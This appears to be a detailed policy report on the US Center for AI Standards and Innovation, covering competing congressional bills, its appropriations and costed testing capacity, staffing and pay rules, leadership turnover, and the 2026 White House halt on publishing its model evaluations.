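The two sponsors turned part of this draft into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) describes the bill's licensed auditors and its confidential channel for reporting safety incidents to an under secretary. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

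The proposal for compulsory government testing would bypass CAISI. Representatives Josh Gottheimer (Democrat) and Mike Lawler (Republican) introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) full access to powerful models before release. The agency would examine whether a model could help with cyber attacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. This requirement conflicts with Executive Order 14409, which made the administration's own testing framework voluntary.

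Anthropic has also written a bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess AI companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a listed kind would have 72 hours to tell the department.

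| Proposal | Duties | Authorised money | Right of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI evaluates frontier systems, supports voluntary standards and compares US and rival AI | $20 million a year, fiscal 2027–2032 | None; companies may sign agreements |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft | CAISI evaluates AI systems, writes voluntary standards, licenses auditors and receives incident reports | $100 million a year, 2027–2029, plus fees | Licensed auditors see company materials and report to CAISI |
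| Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | CAISI develops voluntary testing standards and tools; other agencies help run test facilities | congress.wiki lists no sum | None; testing is voluntary |
| Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act | CAISI may benchmark AI, research measurement and support best practice | $10 million, fiscal 2027 only | None; the text rules out compulsory data sharing |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA reviews powerful models for help with cyber attacks and weapons | Mills reports no sum | Full NSA access before release, by law |
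| Anthropic draft | Commerce registers private evaluators and may ask a court to block a model | Bot Mutiny reports no sum | Private evaluators assess companies and models |

Only the Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give government testers a right to access an unreleased model, and those testers would work for an intelligence agency. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would give CAISI audit reports and the power to set rules for auditors. The centre might learn more about a company's safety practices this way than from a voluntary test, but its own staff would still need the company's agreement to test an unreleased model.

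The quality of private audits would depend heavily on who controls the auditors. If companies choose and pay their auditors, Bullock expects the auditors to compete over who causes the least trouble, unless a regulator can set minimum requirements and revoke licences. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would give CAISI those powers. According to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, evaluators could certify themselves under the Anthropic draft, and Commerce could never set standards for them.

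The Anthropic draft also sets a high bar for stopping a model. The danger would have to be imminent and foreseeable, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or a model escaping its developer's control. Commerce would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no deference to the department or the evaluators and would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model. Hashim argues that this could make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now, but says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the company would revise the wording on state laws. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable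 and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his explanation that the draft "doesn't include everything" the company would like to see in law.

### Whether a statute would help

The simplest argument for codifying CAISI is permanence, and Transformer adds that greater stability might help the centre attract talent. A researcher deciding whether to leave an AI company for CAISI has reason to care whether the job will survive the next cabinet change. H.R. 9363 would give that assurance for five years, if Congress also appropriated enough to pay staff.

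NIST's existing power to pay technical experts outside the usual scales dates from 2022 and lapses in 2027. Lieu's bill would extend it by two years, and Young's would extend it to 2035. H.R. 9363 would instead create a separate power for the centre, capped at 15 people. Fifteen well-paid specialists would make a real difference to a body as small as CAISI, but a centre that had to evaluate every important American and foreign model could soon need more. Obernolte tried to remove the cap, which suggests that he thought so too.

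Protection from political pressure is a weaker argument for H.R. 9363. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. The bill would have prevented neither, because it gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal and provides only that the director "may" publish evaluations. It also would not stop the White House from asking staff to report to it informally. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think closer ties to the president could help the centre by bringing it more prominence and money.

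The director's guaranteed place in White House discussions would help more, because CAISI's main problem in the Fable case was that it had evidence but little influence. Still, the guarantee covers formal processes, and a president can take advice elsewhere. Unlike H.R. 9363, Lieu's bill would bind the centre to federal scientific-integrity policies and give staff and outsiders a confidential, anonymous way to report violations. This modest safeguard might deter officials from rewriting a finding, though not from withholding it.

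The most obvious weakness of H.R. 9363 is funding. The bill would turn the centre's tasks, which a secretary can now cut, into duties that only Congress can remove. It would also add classified evaluations, annual reports to Congress and assessments of how widely companies adopt the centre's standards. If Congress kept appropriating about $10 million a year, the centre would have to do more work on roughly its present budget. Even the full $20 million would let it do only "a little bit more" than it does now, Bullock told Transformer. A short-staffed director might well put the annual reports ahead of difficult evaluations, because only the reports have deadlines.

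Critics can also object that a statute would fix the voluntary model in place. The ban on using companies' information for regulation would be a new restriction, and a future Congress that wanted a regulator would have to repeal it. Members who had voted for an AI security centre might also feel that they had dealt with the problem. But CAISI has no compulsory powers today and no secretary can create them by announcement, so Congress would have to pass a further law to create them even if it never passed this one. The sunset clause would also force lawmakers to return to the subject within five years.

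Others see the voluntary model as an advantage. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that building up CAISI in its current form could make it central to cooperation between government and industry. A company has less to fear from showing its weaknesses to a body that cannot punish it, and H.R. 9363's confidentiality rules would reassure it further. The argument is strongest for companies that already want to cooperate, and weak for those that are in a hurry to release a model or expect a bad result.

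Bullock argues for legislating early, even if the first law is weak. He says AI may create serious security problems within a few years, and that only the federal government could manage them. Agencies take years to learn how to regulate something this technical, so they should start building expertise before an emergency. On this view, even a weak centre has value, because its staff would know how to test models when Congress wanted rules. The argument assumes that the centre can keep good staff until then. Bullock also acknowledges that Commerce may not treat the work as a priority, since Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical about AI safety.

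He prefers the Obernolte–Trahan draft because it would give the centre real rule-making power. His criticism is that CAISI could penalise a company for failing to hire an auditor or for withholding records, but the company might not have to act on the auditor's recommendations. He also opposes passing the draft as written because it would override state laws on AI development for three years, including the safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

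That provision has made the stronger bill much harder to pass. According to Transformer, it was too broad for most Democrats, and Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes the conservative Republican Chip Roy calling federal pre-emption a "non-starter". H.R. 9363 avoids that dispute, but it also imposes no requirements on the companies. Lawmakers may settle the centre's existence first and its powers later. H.R. 9363 allows for this by letting the Secretary study whether CAISI should leave NIST and what further authority and money it needs. The study is optional, however, and the Secretary, who controls the centre now, would decide whether to conduct it.

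## The US centre: what Congress appropriated and what it buys

CAISI's money comes from Scientific and Technical Research and Services, the account that pays for NIST's laboratories. For fiscal 2026, which ran from October 2025 to September 2026, Congress allowed the centre up to $10 million. President Trump asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, but Congress had not settled the amount by early December 2026.

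### The first years and a loan

The institute began in November 2023, early in fiscal 2024. Araujo and colleagues put its 2024/25 funding at $10 million. A continuing resolution then covered all of fiscal 2025.

The centre also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The loan is spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, adding about $5 million a year. It dates from before the centre became CAISI, and its purpose is narrower than the centre's present remit. It is meant to help federal agencies adopt AI safely by funding work to build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and develop good practice.

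An agency normally has to repay a loan, at least in part. According to the House Science Committee's summary, Lofgren's withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363 would have authorised "reimbursement of loans". The loans are not identified in the summary, but this one is the most likely.

### The $55 million that was not for CAISI

Congressional negotiators released the text of the fiscal 2026 appropriation on 5 January 2026, more than three months into the fiscal year, and both chambers passed it within ten days by large majorities. The joint explanatory statement sets out how House and Senate negotiators expect agencies to use the money. As quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, it provides "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement science, and "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI.

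NIST must spend at least $55 million on AI, of which no more than $10 million can go to CAISI. If NIST gave CAISI the full $10 million, it would still have to spend at least $45 million on AI elsewhere in the agency.

Much of the other AI money pays for work outside the centre, including research in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. IFP thinks the laboratory's AI portfolio now overlaps considerably with CAISI's remit. This overlap gives NIST's leaders some room to help the centre by sharing work without moving money.

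The Senate Appropriations Committee put NIST's total budget for fiscal 2026 at $1.847 billion. The minimum for AI was about 3% of that total, and the maximum for CAISI was about 0.5%.

### What force the wording has

Like the committee figure in GAO's submarine-signalling case, an explanatory statement does not bind an agency unless the Act adopts it. By that reasoning, NIST would not break the appropriations law merely by giving CAISI $12 million or spending only $50 million on AI.

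Federal Budget IQ reports that the 2026 agreement directs agencies to follow both the Act and the statement, bars them from cutting or redirecting any programme listed in the statement without the committees' prior approval, and requires a spending plan within 45 days of enactment. These controls are legally binding only to the extent that the Act contains them. Any that appear only in the statement put political pressure on agencies but do not bind them by law.

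Congress can make the figures in a committee report binding by referring to them in the bill itself. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026), the House bill for fiscal 2027, provides $1 billion for NIST's research account and requires the agency to spend $274.6 million of it on local projects, in the amounts listed in a table in the committee's report. If the bill were enacted, those amounts would become law. For parts of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's budget, the bill only requires the agency to follow a set procedure before departing from the report's figures. The bill does not mention CAISI and sets neither kind of requirement for it.

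So the centre's figure depends on NIST wanting to keep the committees' goodwill. If the committees did not object, a secretary who supported CAISI could probably give it more than they suggested. The figure also does not show how much CAISI spent. In June 2026, five months after Congress passed the appropriation, a timeline from NIST's budget office listed the fiscal 2026 spending plan as under review by the executive branch.

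### The request for fiscal 2027

The president's budget, published in April 2026, would raise CAISI's funding by $16.053 million, to $27 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing on the request, splits the increase in two. About $11 million would pay for evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to research on frontier models and published evaluations, and to promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The money would also support 34 new posts for AI work, though a few could be outside CAISI because the posts belong to a wider budget programme.

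The same request would cut NIST by 53.8%, from $1,847.1 million to $853.9 million. That percentage exaggerates the loss to NIST's own work, because $663.2 million of the 2026 total was for one-off projects, many outside the agency, that members of Congress had chosen. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a 2026 total of $1,183.9 million without those projects, and the request is about 28% below that. More than half of this smaller cut would come from ending a $175 million programme that advises small manufacturers. NIST's laboratory programmes would lose $114.7 million, or 14%.

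Within the laboratories, the request would raise AI funding by $17 million, to $73 million, while cutting quantum research by $28 million and biotechnology by $19 million. The biotechnology cut is in tension with the plan for CAISI, since biological weapons are among the dangers the centre tests for. CAISI could hire outside biologists, but NIST would have fewer of its own to lend.

### The House and Senate versions

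The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill, H.R. 8845, on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The accompanying report is House Report 119-652. The version prepared for the 13 May meeting provided "up to" $15 million for CAISI (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), which is $5 million above the 2026 maximum and $12 million below the request.

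CAISI's $15 million would also have to cover a new grant programme for securing AI chips and verifying their location. The committee told NIST to run the programme and then publish voluntary standards on the subject, but did not set an amount for the grants. If they took $5 million, the centre would have $10 million for everything else, the same as in 2026. Location checks could help the government enforce export controls, but they have little to do with testing models.

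The report gives NIST other AI work. The agency would have 180 days from enactment to produce guidance on the risks of open-source models and a security framework covering AI supply chains, model validation and continuous monitoring. The committee also wants help for small businesses using AI and voluntary standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Most of these instructions go to NIST as a whole, so other staff might do the work. But the committee links the security framework to CAISI, and writing it could easily occupy several of the small centre's staff.

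The House rejected most of the president's proposed cuts to NIST, but not those to the laboratories. Excluding local projects, its bill provides $725.4 million for laboratory programmes, slightly less than the president requested. Extra money for CAISI would therefore have to come from other laboratory work. The bill makes the research account's money available "until expended", so if CAISI could not hire fast enough to spend its share in one year, NIST could keep the remainder for the next.

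The Senate's text came six months later, in a draft bill dated 12 November and marked as preparation for a committee vote (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and includes AI among the fields the money should support, but gives no separate sum for CAISI. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also includes AI among its research priorities. The House total is higher, at $1.3 billion, but includes $274.6 million for local projects.

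### The stopgap

Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without a full appropriation, and a continuing resolution is keeping agencies open until 11 December. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* (Irene Ngun, 19 November) described both the funding levels and the conditions attached to them as unsettled. As of early December, Congress still had to pass the full appropriation, extend the continuing resolution or let funding lapse.

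At last year's rate, CAISI's share for the 72 days to 11 December would be about $2 million, compared with about $5.3 million under the president's request. A full-year stopgap like the one in 2025 would give the centre $17 million less than the request. Stopgaps also usually ban new activities, which would probably delay the House's chip grants.

The stopgap may leave CAISI shorter of money than it appears from those figures, because the loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026. If CAISI used the loan on schedule, it had about $15 million last year and is now funded at an annual rate of $10 million, a third less. The House's $15 million would only restore last year's level, before any chip grants or loan repayments.

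NIST could reduce the $17 million shortfall itself. IFP estimates that roughly 70% of the research account is flexible and that NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over it. The shortfall is about 2% of what NIST had for laboratory programmes in 2026. Covering it would still take money from other laboratories in a tight year, and the committees would expect NIST to ask them first.

| Fiscal year | Amount for CAISI | Status |
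|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $10 million | Funding reported by Araujo and colleagues |
| 2025–2026 | $10 million over two years | Loan from the Technology Modernization Fund |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated to NIST; CAISI's maximum is in the explanatory statement |
| 2027 | $27 million | Requested by the president |
| 2027 | Up to $15 million | House committee report, prepared for the May vote |
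| 2027 | No separate sum in the summary | Senate draft, with $1.1 billion for NIST |
| 2027, to 11 December | About $2 million | Estimate at the 2026 rate under the stopgap |

### Why the published figures differ

Published accounts put CAISI's current budget at $10 million, $11 million or $15 million. Congress intended the centre to receive at most $10 million from the 2026 appropriation. IFP's $15 million is an operating budget, which adds half of the loan. Both figures are correct, but only the $10 million is comparable with the $27 million request. The request would raise the centre's yearly appropriation by 170% and its operating budget by 80%.

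The $11 million is probably the 2026 figure after a small technical adjustment. The request adds $0.947 million in "adjustments" to NIST's existing AI budget before it adds $16.053 million for expansion. If the whole adjustment belongs to CAISI, the centre starts at $10.947 million and the expansion brings it to exactly $27 million. The $11 million in the House Science Committee's paper is a different figure, which is part of the increase.

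Slides by Gates and Szakal, who work on NIST's budget and planning, give another total, with CAISI rising "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M". The two seem to have added the full $17 million increase for AI to a starting figure that already included the adjustment, and so counted nearly $1 million twice.

### What the money buys

IFP's cost model provides a way to turn these budgets into staff and computing. It takes a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits, buildings and administration. One post then costs about $350,000 a year. IFP adds 10% of staff costs for other overheads. It then takes 10% of that larger sum for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. Altogether, each post brings about $454,000 in spending:

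$350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $454,000

The president's request for an increase of $16.053 million for 34 posts works out at about $472,000 a post, only 4% more than the model's figure. At $350,000 a post, salaries and related costs would take $11.9 million of the increase, leaving about $4.2 million for computing, contracts and everything else.

The table below applies the model to three budgets. Each test is the large cyber evaluation costed earlier, which consists of 480 attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. It costs about $21,840 in model charges and takes 150 days of staff time. The assumption is that half of CAISI's staff run tests for 220 days a year, while the others build tests, write standards or support the centre. In the final column, each attempt can use up to 1 billion tokens, which raises the model charges to about $437,000 per evaluation.

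| Annual budget | Posts | Computing money | Tests that staff could run | Tests that computing money covers | Billion-token tests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 22 | $0.7 million | 16 | 31 | 1 |
| $27 million | 59 | $1.8 million | 43 | 84 | 4 |
| $100 million | 220 | $6.8 million | 161 | 310 | 15 |

The $100 million row is the annual sum in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment to H.R. 9363. The House Science Committee's Republican website lists the amendment under his name, which supports Roll Call's account that he formally offered it.

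With $10 million, CAISI could run about 16 large tests a year, enough for five models if each new model needs separate tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. American and Chinese companies release many more models than that, so the centre would have to choose which to test. With $27 million it could cover about 14 models, and with $100 million more than 50.

For tests of this size, the centre runs out of staff well before it runs out of money for computing, but for the longest tasks the money runs out first. At a billion tokens per attempt, a $10 million centre could afford only one test and a $100 million centre only 15. As models take on work that lasts weeks, the 8% that IFP sets aside for computing will look increasingly inadequate. Developers could reduce the cost by giving CAISI free use of their models, but that would make the centre more dependent on the companies it assesses.

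The number of staff each budget can support also depends heavily on pay. The model uses the same cost for every post, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. If the average post cost $500,000 instead of $350,000, the three budgets would pay for about 15, 42 and 154 people.

### IFP's estimate of what CAISI needs

IFP priced two versions of CAISI, starting from the tasks the Trump administration has given the centre, mainly in the AI Action Plan of July 2025. It interviewed people at leading evaluation organisations and compared CAISI's staffing with that of bodies such as UK AISI.

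A "limited" centre would cost $26 million a year. It could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models for the most serious risks, write baseline standards and do some research on foreign AI. It would do little to guide what intelligence agencies collect and have few staff to work with industry or international standards bodies. The president's request would pay for roughly this version, but the House's maximum is $11 million short.

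An "equipped" centre would cost $84 million and carry out every task. The largest part, $24.6 million, would be for developing evaluations and standards. Monitoring AI progress and running the tests would cost $13.7 million, dealings with industry and other countries $10.2 million, and bringing AI expertise into government $3.5 million. These four categories come to $52 million. Adding one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and IFP's percentages for overheads, contracts and computing, brings the total to between $74 million and $79 million. The remaining $5 million to $10 million presumably covers leadership and other staff outside the four categories.

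Some of IFP's assumptions probably make its estimate too low. It assumes that a test will last many years before needing a major update, which would free engineers for other work. But Claude Mythos Preview was too capable for UK AISI's main cyber suite, which suggests that tests may need updating much sooner. If so, CAISI would have to keep most of its engineers building tests.

IFP's comparison with Britain is less convincing, because testing a given model costs about the same in both countries, whatever the size of their governments. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave its centre the same share of government spending as the UK gives UK AISI. The cost of the work is a better basis for the budget, and IFP itself puts that cost at a tenth of the $850 million.

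IFP wants Congress to raise the appropriation and pass the EPIC Act, which would create a foundation to bring private and philanthropic money into NIST's work. It also lists steps the administration could take alone, such as moving money within NIST or drawing on a Commerce Department fund for non-recurring expenses, typically worth tens of millions of dollars a year. The fund would suit one-off purchases better than salaries, which CAISI would have to find money for again the following year.

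### Reasons to spend less, or elsewhere

A rapid budget increase might lead mainly to unfilled posts rather than more tests. On IFP's costs, going from $15 million to $84 million would take the centre from about 33 posts to 185. H.R. 9363 allows special pay for only 15 experts, and the other posts would be hard to fill at ordinary government pay. This hiring difficulty is a good reason to grow over several years, particularly if unspent money carries over. It is a weaker reason to oppose $27 million, which would add about as many posts as the centre's operating budget can support now.

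CAISI also has no power to demand access to models, and more funding would not change that. A member of Congress who thinks access is the main obstacle could reasonably want a law on that first. But CAISI can test released models and foreign open-weight models without anyone's permission, and it would struggle to cover even those on a $10 million budget.

Industry and other agencies may be better placed to do part of the work. IFP itself gives general tests of ability little staff time, since industry does them well. It also expects the departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because they already employ the specialists. An extra million dollars could therefore buy more weapons expertise at a national laboratory than at NIST. But weapons specialists do not necessarily know how to get a model to show its full ability. If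 each agency hired its own people for that, the agencies would compete for the few who can do it.

The Economy Act offers a compromise, since it already lets one federal agency buy services from another. The Energy Department could pay CAISI to evaluate a model while supplying the weapons expertise itself. Congress could then fund the agencies that need evaluations without paying for several separate testing teams. IFP regards such payments as a stopgap, too piecemeal to support even the limited centre. They would also do little for basic research on testing methods, because an agency that needs one model evaluated has little reason to pay for better tests of later models.

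## The US centre: staff, leadership and control over publication

CAISI probably has 30 to 45 staff, though NIST publishes no headcount. The centre has had no permanent director since July 2026, and White House officials have restricted what it publishes since June.

### How many people work there

In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues put the US institute's staff at about a dozen. By July 2026, according to Transformer, the British institute, AISI, had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. AISI lists more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. If Transformer compared only technical staff, CAISI had roughly 30. If it counted everyone at AISI, CAISI could be larger.

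The budget points to a similar size. On IFP's costs, the $15 million operating budget for fiscal 2026 would support about 33 posts, but IFP assumes that everyone earns top-of-scale pay. CBO (2024), the budget office of Congress, put the average cost of a NIST employee at $250,000 in 2025. Adding IFP's allowances for overheads, contracts and computing gives a lower cost per post:

$250,000 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $324,500

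At CBO's cost per post, $15 million would support about 46 posts. Without the loan, the $10 million appropriation would support 31 posts at CBO's cost or 22 at IFP's. CAISI may have fewer people than it can afford, since ABC News reported in November that the centre had lost staff. On IFP's figure, the 34 posts in the president's request would roughly double the centre's size.

NIST also gives no breakdown by type of worker. Employees are on NIST's payroll, while detailees are on loan from another federal agency, which may still pay their salaries. Fellows and guest researchers usually come from a university or non-profit for a fixed period, and contractors work for an outside firm. CAISI could therefore have more people working for it than its budget implies.

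NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams. The cyber and chem/bio teams build and run tests for cyber, chemical and biological dangers. The frontier assessment team compares American and foreign models and works with developers before release. The agent security team studies how attackers can hijack AI agents. The applied systems team measures how people use AI in real work, and the partnerships team manages agreements with companies and drafts guidelines. If CAISI has 33 posts and one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, teams would average about five people, and two resignations could remove much of what a team knows about its own tests.

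None of the six teams was hiring when NIST last updated the page, on 30 September 2026. Nine months earlier, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* had invited software engineers, biologists and cyber specialists to get in touch. NIST gives no reason for the change. The update came on the last day of the fiscal year, and either the stopgap budget about to start or the lack of a permanent director could explain it.

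### The routes in

An ordinary civil service appointment starts with a job description and a grade on the General Schedule, the main federal pay scale. NIST advertises the post, and personnel staff screen and rate the applicants, giving preference to military veterans. The manager chooses from the highest-rated group and makes an offer, subject to a background check. This process works reasonably well for common jobs but less well for hiring someone who can draw out a model's full hacking ability, because few personnel officers can judge that skill from an application.

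Direct hire skips the rating stage. If the Office of Personnel Management agrees that candidates are scarce or the need is critical, a manager can advertise a post and appoint any qualified applicant. The office approved this for several AI-related occupations in December 2023. Direct hire saves time, but salaries stay on the General Schedule.

NIST can also recruit critical technical experts outside the normal process and pay them more. A manager identifies a person with a rare skill, NIST documents why it needs that skill, and NIST and the candidate agree terms. The authority expires in 2027. Congress did not pass a House bill, costed by CBO in *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024* (2024), that would have extended it to 2029. H.R. 9363 would give the centre its own version of the authority, capped at 15 people.

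A university or qualifying non-profit can lend someone to NIST under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. The two institutions sign an agreement on the person's duties and who pays. The researcher can stay on the home institution's payroll while NIST reimburses some or all of the cost. An assignment lasts up to two years and can be extended for two more, after which the researcher returns to the home institution. AI companies cannot lend staff this way. IFP counts these assignments among its stopgaps.

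The institute also takes staff on temporary assignment from other agencies, and some become permanent. MeriTalk reported that Conrad Stosz, previously director of AI at the White House budget office, joined on such an assignment in April 2024 and became the institute's full-time head of policy that August.

Outside researchers can also contribute without joining the staff. The applied systems team takes part in a National Academies research fellowship that accepts applications twice a year, and CAISI has a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit. Senator Young's bill would set research-security rules for temporary fellows from outside government, according to congress.wiki. These rules would matter more at CAISI than at most laboratories because a visitor could learn how to defeat an unreleased model's safeguards.

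### Pay, clearances and conflicts of interest

The highest General Schedule salary in Washington was $195,200 in 2025, almost exactly the same as the top ordinary salary at UK AISI. IFP thinks CAISI must pay senior researchers and team leaders more than that to compete with industry, and suggests using the government's senior scientific posts or appointments outside the competitive service. The senior scientific posts paid up to $225,700 in 2025 at agencies with an approved appraisal system.

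In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic commonly advertised research jobs with base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. The ceiling in H.R. 9363, the vice president's official rate, was $289,400. The special pay authorities therefore narrow the gap but don't close it, so CAISI has to attract people who want the work for reasons other than pay. It has attracted some, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* records that he became the institute's head of AI safety in 2024, and Transformer reported that he still held the post in July 2026.

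CAISI jobs require US citizenship and in-person work in Washington or San Francisco. The citizenship rule excludes many researchers in a field that recruits worldwide. NIST does not list a security clearance among the general requirements, and CAISI's mission is to lead unclassified evaluations. But testers need a clearance to read classified intelligence about the attack methods a foreign intelligence service is using. A 2004 law set a goal of deciding 90% of clearance applications within an average of 60 days. By late 2024, a new top-secret clearance took about eight months, which is longer than many models stay at the frontier.

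Conflict-of-interest rules affect recruits from AI companies most. A federal criminal law, 18 U.S.C. 208, bars federal employees from working on matters that would affect their own or their spouse's financial interests. Someone who holds Anthropic shares could not evaluate an Anthropic model without selling them or getting a waiver. Small holdings of publicly traded shares are exempt, but shares in private companies, which can be difficult to sell, are not. Ethics rules also generally bar new officials from matters involving an employer they left within the past year, unless the agency decides that the government's need outweighs the appearance of bias.

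The same law covers people on loan from universities and non-profits, and it treats the home institution's financial interests as their own. In a large agency, a colleague can take over when an official has to step aside, but a five-person cyber team may have only one specialist in a given kind of attack. The companies whose models most need testing are also the most likely former employers of its staff.

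### The directors

Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the first director, took office in February 2024 and left a year later, shortly after President Trump's return. Craig Burkhardt was acting head of NIST when the institute became CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST (2025). By March 2026 Andrew Kane was the centre's chief of staff, according to NIST slides (2026).

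In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director, but he lasted four days. A department official told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that Commerce had decided to move in a different direction. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) describes this as a change of plan while Burns was still completing the entry process, whereas Transformer and the Associated Press describe it as a removal.

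The department gave no further reason. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the decision to Burns's ties to Anthropic, and Transformer partly attributes it to the administration's hostility towards the company. The timing makes this plausible, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared the company a risk to the military supply chain. If the explanation is right, the administration treated experience at a leading developer as a disqualification, although few people acquire the relevant skills anywhere else.

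Chris Fall, who ran the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, took over the same month and resigned on 20 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment was always meant to be temporary, but in April a department spokesman had called him the centre's "next Director" without mentioning a time limit.

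Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became acting director of CAISI as well. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had run NIST for three weeks when he took the post. CAISI reports directly to the NIST director, so Raman now supervises his own work there while also running the rest of NIST. In July Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by 8 November.

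Testing can continue without a permanent director. NIST lists a CAISI release about GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August, after Fall resigned. But an acting director with another full-time job is less able to recruit senior staff, argue for money inside the department or resist an instruction from the White House.

### The halt in publication

On 9 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order on AI. CAISI was to continue testing models and sharing results within government. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's account, which names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. The instruction came as officials grew more worried that people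 could use advanced models for cyber attacks or biological weapons.

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a letter dated 26 June, which his office released on 30 June (Budd, 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued that open findings help outside researchers and companies, and that CAISI's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had warned American businesses about insecure models. He supported a role for the National Security Agency and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and copied in the Commerce Secretary, who formally controls the centre.

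NIST's release list shows that CAISI published several items after the halt began, although the Associated Press wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on 17 July, the joint report on Kimi K3 followed six days later, and the centre later covered GLM-5.3. All three models are Chinese. CAISI has also issued guidance on handling incidents during AI training and testing, and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people with a task, which is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

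The centre had already published little about individual American models. Its predecessor published results of joint pre-release tests with the British institute in late 2024, but most model reports since the June 2025 renaming have been about Chinese systems. The pause therefore mainly prevented a new series of reports on American models rather than ending an existing one, just as those models were becoming much better at hacking.

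CAISI has also reportedly stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August about these reports. Khanna (2026) pointed out that the administration's own AI Action Plan directs the centre to research the subject and to publish evaluations "as appropriate", a phrase that gives officials room to withhold them. The centre's recruitment page listed measuring foreign political bias among its projects in December 2025, but its careers page in September 2026 does not. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still includes "malign foreign influence", so CAISI may be doing the work without releasing it.

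### What unpublished results can do

An evaluation can be useful to government without a public report. CAISI writes briefings and memos for officials and works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. If it found that a new model could break into a common type of industrial control system, it could warn the operators before attackers learned of the weakness, and tell the developer which safeguard had failed. Under an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, CAISI can also support testing when the government chooses AI products. A company could lose a sale because of a poor result.

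Secrecy can also make a finding more specific, because a classified memo can include working attack methods that a public report has to leave out. Companies may share more about an unreleased product if they know its faults will not appear in a press release.

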